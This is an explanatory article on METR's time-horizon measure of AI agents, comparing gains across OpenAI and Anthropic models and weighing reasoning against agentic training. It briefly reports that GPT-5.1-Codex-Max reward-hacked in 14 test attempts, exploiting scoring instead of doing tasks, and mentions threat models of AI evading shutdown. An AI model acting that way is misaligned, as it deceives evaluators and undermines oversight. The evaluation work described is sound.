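# Time-horizon gains of AI agents from o1 to the Codex models, and what training explains them

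## What is a time horizon, and what are reasoning and agentic training?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, based on the time a skilled human would need. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* collects the figures for newer models.

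*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of its o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes, with a doubling roughly every seven months. Towards the end of that period, developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason at length before answering, as with OpenAI's o1, and to work as agents, as with OpenAI's Codex models for programming. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in time horizons comes from each kind of training, partly because of how METR builds the measure and partly because the two kinds of training overlap.

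### Timing people, running agents

METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and adds bonuses for success and speed. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours long. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein said METR uses the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and it did not want them to dominate the estimate.

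When METR has no usable human times for a task, it relies on an expert's guess. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that this applies to 29% of the tasks in the early 2026 version. The guesses are concentrated among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR also discards failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The estimated pace of growth is therefore much more reliable than the horizon of any single model.

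The tasks come from three collections. Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, has 66 one-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, and the right choice is "credentials.txt". METR wrote these because it needed tasks that a model as weak as GPT-2 could attempt.

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), whose tasks range from a minute to about 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the agent gets sample data files in one format and the same data in another, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. RE-Bench is a handful of machine-learning research problems, each of which METR rates at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a small language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) and has to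 recover as much of the model's performance as it can. This problem has no single right answer, so METR counts an attempt as a success if it matches the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on it.

METR has changed its mix of tasks over time, so figures from different versions are not directly comparable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's newest results.

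Then the agents attempt the same tasks, six to eight times each. A language model only produces text, so METR wraps it in a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, passes back results and manages its memory. In METR's simplest scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. A more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, has the model propose six commands, score each, and run the best. METR first tries out scaffolds and prompts on separate practice tasks. This is *elicitation*, work meant to bring out what the model can already do, and it can change the estimated horizon a lot. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though not on exactly the same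 tasks.

An attempt also has a *token budget*, the most text a model may read and write before METR stops it (a token is a word or a fragment of one). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then, but tokens beyond the first five million helped only modestly. A smaller budget can make a model seem less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the time a task takes a human predicts how much computation an agent needs for it, at least in software and cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

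Finally, METR looks for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed that 14 of these were cheating. METR re-scored those 14 attempts, about 4% of the total, as failures, which cut the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

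### From success rates to a horizon

At this point METR has a success rate for each agent on each task, and agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. To turn this into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is as long as the horizon, *h/t* is 1, its logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-b}$. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that make the agent's observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks that belong to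 large families of similar ones.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes a convenient worked example. METR first reported a horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds four times in five) of about 30 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so at 30 minutes the exponent has to satisfy

$$b \cdot \log_2(162/30) = \ln 4, \qquad b = \frac{1.386}{2.43} \approx 0.57.$$

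For an eight-hour task, $\log_2(162/480)$ is about −1.57, and

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.57 \times 1.57}} \approx 0.29.$$

By the same curve, this agent would finish about 69% of one-hour tasks and nearly 30% of tasks that take a person a full working day. An agent can therefore fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and finish some that are longer.

These estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and if the slope stays at 0.57, the chance of success on the eight-hour task is between about 18% and 44%. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

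Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, failures on easy tasks can raise the estimated horizon. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those few failures had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further out. Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They find that a 30-minute task is hardly harder for AI systems than a two-minute one, so a rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

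### What a horizon does not measure

An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a human, though it is most often misread as meaning that the agent can run by itself for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

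A task's length also differs from its intellectual difficulty. Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a simple differential equation may take people who can solve it no longer than multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea hard to pin down. This distinction is important for comparing training methods. A problem that only a few hundred people in the world could solve still counts as short if those people solve it in an hour, so a model could in principle become vastly better at such problems while its time horizon hardly changed.

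The measure also does not cover all work, since the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026), a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, the human times used for comparison reflect someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and in one case needed 81 minutes for a five-minute fix.

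*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own research. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution, because Naam derived the estimates from a general index of model ability instead of taking METR's measurements directly. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

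### Reasoning training and agentic training

Reasoning training and agentic training are both reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The two kinds of training differ in what happens during an episode, which is one attempt from the opening prompt to the score.

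In *reasoning training*, an episode begins with a self-contained problem, usually from mathematics, science or programming. Before answering, the model writes a *chain of thought*, in which it tries approaches, checks them and drops the ones that fail. A program then compares the answer with a known solution or runs it against tests, and the model is rewarded only for the correctness of its final answer. The chain of thought may run to many thousands of words, but the episode has only one step because nothing outside the model responds until the model has finished. A *reasoning-first model* is one whose developer described mainly this kind of training and disclosed little or nothing about tool use.

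In *agentic training* an episode begins with a goal and a place to work, such as a folder of code and a terminal. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues another, perhaps for dozens or hundreds of steps. The reward depends on the outcome, such as whether the program now passes its tests or the agent has found the right document. Mistakes persist until the model notices and repairs them, so a file it deletes at step 5 can still be missing at step 50. The whole episode also gets a single score at the end, which makes it harder to tell which actions helped. Kwa and colleagues call this "agency training" and describe it as outcome-based reinforcement learning that makes models capable of many sequential actions towards completing a task.

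Reasoning training and agentic training are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Suppose a developer wanted to train a model on something like the 56-minute HCAST task about converting data files. In reasoning training, the developer could paste the sample files into the prompt. The model would work out the conversion rules in its chain of thought and write a script, and a grader would run the script on fresh files and reward a correct result. In agentic training, the developer could put the files on a disk and give the model a terminal. The model would open the files, write a first script, run it, see that the dates come out wrong, fix them, run it again and submit after thirty commands. The grader would check the script in the same way, so the only difference is that the model could try things out before submitting. If the developer allowed a single trial run in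 the first version, it would be hard to say which kind of training it was.

The skills overlap as well. Working out why the dates are wrong takes reasoning with or without a terminal, and a model that has learned to recheck its work in a chain of thought has practised a skill that also helps when a command fails. But it has not practised reading real error messages, keeping track of which files it has changed, or deciding when to stop investigating. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Tool use fairly clearly comes from agentic training and logical reasoning from reasoning training, but either kind of training could improve reliability and adaptation to mistakes.

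Both methods depend on automatic checking. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's tasks also need automatic scoring, and a typical HCAST task has the same form as an agentic training episode, with instructions, tools, many steps and a score at the end. METR acknowledged in its January note that anything a program can grade can serve as a training environment, so a test that did not overstate real-world ability would have to be more realistic than the developers' own environments. Some of any jump in horizon after agentic training may therefore come from practice on tasks that resemble the test.

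### Why the difference matters

The evidence so far fits more than one explanation for the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster at about the time the first reasoning models came out that year. Kwa and colleagues suggest that agentic training could explain the faster growth in horizons. Both explanations cover the same years, so timing alone cannot show which is right. The answer would affect forecasts, since Kwa and colleagues allow that the agentic training of 2024 and 2025 may have been a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which growth would slow.

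The larger reason for asking concerns the control of AI. People want AI that reasons well for science and mathematics, and for checking the work of other AI systems. The dangers METR watches most closely come from AI acting unsupervised for long stretches. They include AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run itself while evading shutdown. A developer or regulator might therefore hope to get the reasoning without the autonomy by training models to reason without agentic training.

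Whether that could work depends on what lengthens the horizon. If reasoning training alone does, withholding agentic training would not limit autonomy, and any model that got better at math would also be able to complete longer tasks on its own. If most of the gain comes from agentic training, withholding it might limit autonomy. It is also possible that reasoning training builds most of the ability and a small amount of agentic training is enough to bring it out. Withholding agentic training would then work only as long as nobody else could train the model further, which makes it a weak safeguard for any model whose weights are public.

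## Which releases raised the time horizon most?

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 arguably made the largest gains. On METR's original set of tasks, each raised the time horizon of its developer's models by about one and a quarter doublings in a single release. The measured gain for OpenAI's o1-preview was as large, but it was from 9 to 22 minutes, and a doubling seems to mean much less in that range. Claude Opus 4.6 may have made a similar gain in only ten weeks, though its estimate is far less certain.

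METR has used three versions of its task suite. TH1, from March 2025, has 170 tasks, and TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228. TH2 followed in November 2026 with much longer tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1, so every comparison below stays within one version. The size of a jump in doublings is

$$\text{gain} = \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

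where the two *h*'s are the new and old horizons. On TH1.1, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4 one of 101 minutes. The gain is $\log_2(101/60)$, or 0.75 doublings. Anthropic released the two models 87 days apart, so at that pace a full doubling would take 87/0.75, or 116 days.

| Model | Release date | Suite | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Gain in doublings | Days per doubling |
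|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | TH1 | 9 | 4–18 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | TH1 | about 22 | – | 1.26 | 97 |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | TH1 | about 39 | – | 0.83 | 102 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | TH1 | 94 | 48–165 | 1.27 | 104 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | TH1 | 138 | 68–281 | 0.55 | 204 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | TH1 | 173 | 81–411 | 0.33 | 319 |
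| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | TH1.1 | 121 | 74–201 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | TH1.1 | 214 | 117–480 | 0.82 | 137 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | TH1 | 56 | 28–94 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | TH1 | 86 | 44–144 | 0.62 | 141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | TH1 | 114 | 56–215 | 0.41 | 184 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | TH1 | 122 | 59–252 | 0.10 | 562 |
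| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | TH1 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 1.24 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | TH1.1 | 60 | 32–106 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | TH1.1 | 101 | 58–170 | 0.75 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | TH1.1 | 320 | 170–729 | 1.66 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | TH1.1 | about 720 | 320–3,960 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 50 to 60 |

Most of these horizons come from METR's January 2026 comparison of TH1 and TH1.1. The two o1 figures come from the original 2025 data. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the Opus 4.6 estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

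### Size and speed

On TH1, the three largest gains are nearly equal: 1.27 doublings for o3, 1.26 for o1-preview and 1.24 for Opus 4.5. Small differences between estimates can reorder them. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at 110 minutes instead of the 94 in METR's January comparison, which would raise its gain over o1 to 1.50 doublings.

There are two reasons to discount the o1-preview figure. First, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI systems, and the whole step from GPT-4o to o1-preview falls inside that range. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their improved fit puts the estimate outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, their fit and METR's nearly coincide, so this problem barely affects o3 or Opus 4.5. Second, METR slightly modified its scaffold for o1-preview and o1, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time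 Horizons*, so part of the step up from GPT-4o, and part of the step from o1 to o3, could be due to the scaffold.

Opus 4.5 has the largest gain on TH1.1, at 1.66 doublings over Opus 4. But that gain spans three releases, because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in between, and METR's January comparison has no TH1.1 estimates for those two. On TH1, where METR measured all four models, the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 was 1.75 doublings: 0.41 for Opus 4.1, 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.24 for Opus 4.5. By those estimates, Opus 4.5 would account for about 70% of the gain.

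However, this split depends on the software used to run the tasks. When METR ran the TH1 tasks on the software it was about to switch to, Sonnet 4.5 scored 164 minutes instead of 122, and Opus 4.5 scored 270 instead of 289. This shrinks the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 from 1.24 doublings to 0.72. The Opus line clearly improved a lot between May and November 2025, but how much of that gain came from Opus 4.5 is much less clear.

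Ranking the releases by speed gives a different order. Opus 4.5 was fastest on TH1, at 45 days per doubling, or 78 on the newer software. Opus 4.6 took 50 to 60 days, so it ranks just behind Opus 4.5 or ahead of it, depending on which figure is used. OpenAI's three releases from o1-preview to o3 each took about 100 days per doubling, although their gains differed greatly in size. GPT-5 took 204 days on TH1 and 137 on TH1.1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the slowest of the OpenAI models, at 319 days.

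I would put less weight on speed than on size, because it depends on the release calendar.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out 56 days apart, so a modest error in either horizon greatly changes the apparent pace. Over the longer span from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the horizon gained 1.34 doublings in 111 days, or one every 83 days. METR also skips some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had no METR horizon as of August 2026. Any gain from a skipped model is counted in the next one METR measures.

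Large jumps seemed to be missing from 2025 before Opus 4.5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that fast progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than before and "didn't involve any very large jumps", despite much more reinforcement learning. The TH1 figures for Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, all between 0.4 and 0.6 doublings, fit that description, but the figure for o3 fits it less well.

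### Why overlapping intervals do not make two models equal

Nearly all the intervals in the table overlap with their neighbours. On TH1.1, o3's interval extends up to 201 minutes and GPT-5's extends down to 117. The errors in the two estimates are not independent, so this overlap alone does not put GPT-5's improvement over o3 in doubt.

METR computes the intervals by randomly resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refitting the horizon each time. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The spread of results mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite, since tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for language models, the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 will both be too long, but the ratio between them may still be about right.

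The effect on a gain follows from the usual formula for the variance of a difference. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard errors of the two horizons, in doublings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, then

$$\sigma_{\text{gain}}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

On TH1.1, the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is 1.66 doublings. Its 95% range is about 0.4 to 3.0 if the two models' errors are independent, and 0.9 to 2.4 if their correlation is 0.7. These ranges use standard errors of about 0.40 doublings for Opus 4 and 0.54 for Opus 4.5, calculated by dividing the width of each model's 95% interval by 3.92. For Opus 4, that width is 1.55 doublings.

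The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. Kwa and colleagues call the errors "highly correlated", and they found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, but that is a related quantity and not the same one. Here is what the assumption does to the three gains on TH1.1 that rest on January figures:

| Release | Gain in doublings | Range if errors are independent | Range if the correlation is 0.7 |
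|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 over Opus 4 | 1.66 | 0.4 to 3.0 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| GPT-5 over o3 | 0.82 | −0.4 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Opus 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75 | −0.4 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 1.4 |

Given correlated errors, all three models probably improved on their predecessors, but the order of their gains is less certain. Opus 4.5 probably gained the most, though its range overlaps with the other two, and the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are indistinguishable. The gap of 0.03 doublings between o3 and Opus 4.5 on TH1 is far too small to be meaningful.

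Errors in the human times also tend to cancel when comparing models. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would substantially change GPT-5's estimated horizon of three and a half hours, but if the same factor applied to o3, the ratio between their horizons would stay the same. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%.

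The cancellation is weaker when two horizons are far apart, because they then depend on different tasks. METR's guesses about how long its eight-hour tasks take people strongly affect the Opus 4.5 estimate but have less effect on the Opus 4 estimate. Even on a shared scale, a few tasks that suit one model better than another can distort the comparison. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of the progress of 2025 took place. The commenter also said the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity, so training on security puzzles could raise a model's horizon without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

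On 83% of tasks, a model either passes every attempt or fails every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this share would be about 60% if attempts were independent. A sixth attempt at the same task therefore adds little information, and narrowing the intervals much would require more tasks.

### How changes to the test moved the scores

In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some for confusing instructions and others for scoring that had errors or was easy to exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

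The estimated horizons of individual models changed by very different amounts. GPT-5 rose by 55%, o3 by 29%, Opus 4 by 18%, Opus 4.5 by 11% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but one GPT-4 version fell to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval, which began at 4.0. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 grew from 0.55 doublings to 0.82, although neither model had changed. The gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 shrank slightly, from 1.75 doublings to 1.66.

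METR separated the two changes by running some models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software. For o3, the results were:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| TH1.1 tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o both did better with Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with it and 6.0 without it. Both models' differences in average score were statistically significant, and METR took them as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or the prompts. On the new tasks, the difference almost disappeared. The rise in o3's horizon therefore came from the change in tasks, and the switch away from Vivaria, if anything, lowered it.

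The measured gain from GPT-4o to o3, a period that covers the arrival of reasoning models, depends on the version of the test. On TH1 with Vivaria, the time horizon doubled about 3.4 times in 338 days. On the TH1.1 tasks with Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon is lower, at 5 minutes, and o3's is higher, at 119 minutes, which makes about 4.6 doublings over the same period. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity, and neither number is the single true gain.

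The larger suite made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected what it called "a regularization mistake" in its measurements. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. A stronger penalty flattens METR's logistic curve, which lengthens the estimated horizon of a model that passes most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues had found that the penalty's strength had little effect on the long-run trend. It has more effect on the estimate for a single model near the top of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

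The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours. The table uses the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. All the other TH1.1 figures, and the gains calculated from them, are based on the January values from before the correction.

The order of those gains does not depend on the correction. Opus 4.5's gain over Opus 4 would equal GPT-5's gain over o3 only if Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 44%, from 320 minutes to about 179, with the other three models unchanged. A correction as large as the one to Opus 4.6 would leave Opus 4.5's gain well ahead.

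The correction does affect the measured gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because only the Opus 4.6 figure is corrected. If the correction left Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the gain is 1.2 doublings. If it lowered Opus 4.5 by the same 17%, the gain is 1.4. Either would be one of the largest single-release gains on record, and Anthropic made it in only 73 days. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to more than two and a half doublings.

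### Running out of long tasks

That interval is wide because of *saturation*, which means that a model passes too much of a test for the test to measure it well. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks shorter than the horizon, which the model usually passes, and many longer ones, which it usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. Very few are longer than 12 hours, as they would need to be to test a model with a 12-hour horizon.

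By a rough calculation, the suite can barely distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 30-hour horizon. If both have the slope of 0.57 from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max example, the first succeeds on an eight-hour task about 64% of the time and the second about 75%. On a 30-hour task, near the suite's upper limit, the figures are 37% and 50%. Across the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the second model would pass only three or four more than the first. A couple of broken tasks, or a few bad estimates of how long tasks take people, could hide that difference.

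Most of the human completion times for these long tasks are also experts' guesses. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model on the TH1.1 plot. Any ranking of gains on TH1.1 therefore has to stop at about that point, even though the models kept improving.

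TH2 can measure longer horizons than the earlier suites because its tasks take people far longer. On its tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. The difference between that figure and the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 can't be read as progress, since the two suites have different tasks. On TH2, horizons double about every 3.6 months.

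METR also tested models on work that is hard to score automatically. In one exercise, reported by Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model does this kind of work.

Longer tasks may also bring back the problem that affects the o1-preview figure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might not keep rising steadily with human time beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest earlier tasks. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above that, a small improvement could make a model's time horizon appear to double several times at once.

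## Did o1 lag on agentic tasks?

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, lagged on agentic tasks at first. It was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science questions, but as an agent in METR's simplest scaffold, it did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. The gap closed once METR adapted the scaffold to o1-preview. The full o1, released in December, led on some agentic tests but trailed on software tasks. The most likely cause of the lag is that OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to use tools, though the tests are too small to rule out a real weakness on long tasks.

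Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October. The October version is a much stronger agent, so results depend on which version was tested.

### What OpenAI disclosed

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. Its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think during the test. OpenAI did not publish the training problems or explain how it rewarded the answers.

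It also said little about tools. In the system card, a safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI (2024) wrote that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini "are not trained to use code execution or file editing tools". That makes o1-preview an unusually clear example of a reasoning-first model. One might still have expected the habits OpenAI listed, such as noticing a mistake and switching approach, to carry over to tool use.

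The December model is a less clear example. OpenAI added function calling, in which a developer describes a set of tools and the model replies with a request in an exact format. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* reports that the 17 December version did this significantly better than GPT-4o. OpenAI probably trained o1 for function calling, since a model is unlikely to become reliable at exact formats by accident.

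### Exam questions and software repairs

Reasoning training raised scores much more on exam questions than on practical computer tasks. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Odds multiplied by, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 28 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 12 |
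| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 33.2% | 41.4% | 48.9% | 1.9 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 21.0% | 25.8% | 34.5% | 2.0 |

The exam scores come from OpenAI. The first two SWE-bench scores are from the system card, and the third is from VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers*. The Cybench scores come from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, which jointly tested o1 before its release.

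The last column compares odds because the same gain in percentage points means different things at different starting levels. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of success roughly doubled, from 0.50 (0.332/0.668) for GPT-4o to 0.96 (0.489/0.511) for o1. On AIME they rose 28-fold. The comparison is rough because the same improvement in ability moves the score less on a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty, and real software tasks probably vary more than exam questions do. The o1 column also mixes versions of the model, since OpenAI ran the exams in September and the institutes tested an early checkpoint. Still, the gap between mathematics and software is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

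SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A system has to change the code so that it passes tests the system has not seen. Because o1-preview had not been trained to use tools, OpenAI ran it in Agentless, a scaffold that leads a model through fixed steps towards a patch instead of letting it choose its own commands. Its score of 41.4% therefore measures how well o1-preview repairs software when it does not have to act as an agent.

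o1 compares less well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o. In the leaderboard results collected in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), the June version of Sonnet scored 33.6% and the October version 49.0%. By these figures, o1-preview was ahead of Sonnet in September but almost eight points behind a month later. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, scored 40.6% in October, about the same as o1-preview. The December version of o1 scored 48.9%, about level with the October Sonnet.

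Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the scaffolds (the software around the model) differ. GPT-4o scored from 24.0% to 32.6% across its leaderboard entries, depending on the scaffold. The checkpoint matters as well. A near-final o1-preview scored 28.4% in OpenAI's tests, 13 points below the final version. That gap is larger than the one between o1-preview and the October Sonnet.

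OpenAI also tested o1-preview on the questions it uses to interview research engineers. A version without the final safety training beat GPT-4o by 21 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 15 points on the coding questions. OpenAI cautioned that these problems take about an hour while real research projects take months, so a model that does well on them may not do well on longer work.

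### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

METR had only two weeks with o1-preview, receiving an early version on 26 August 2024 and a later one on 3 September, and ending its tests on 9 September. It ran the model on 77 multi-step tasks in virtual environments. According to METR's findings in the system card, o1-preview and o1-mini in a basic scaffold seemed to "struggle to use tools and respond appropriately to feedback from the environment". But both seemed better than any public model at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

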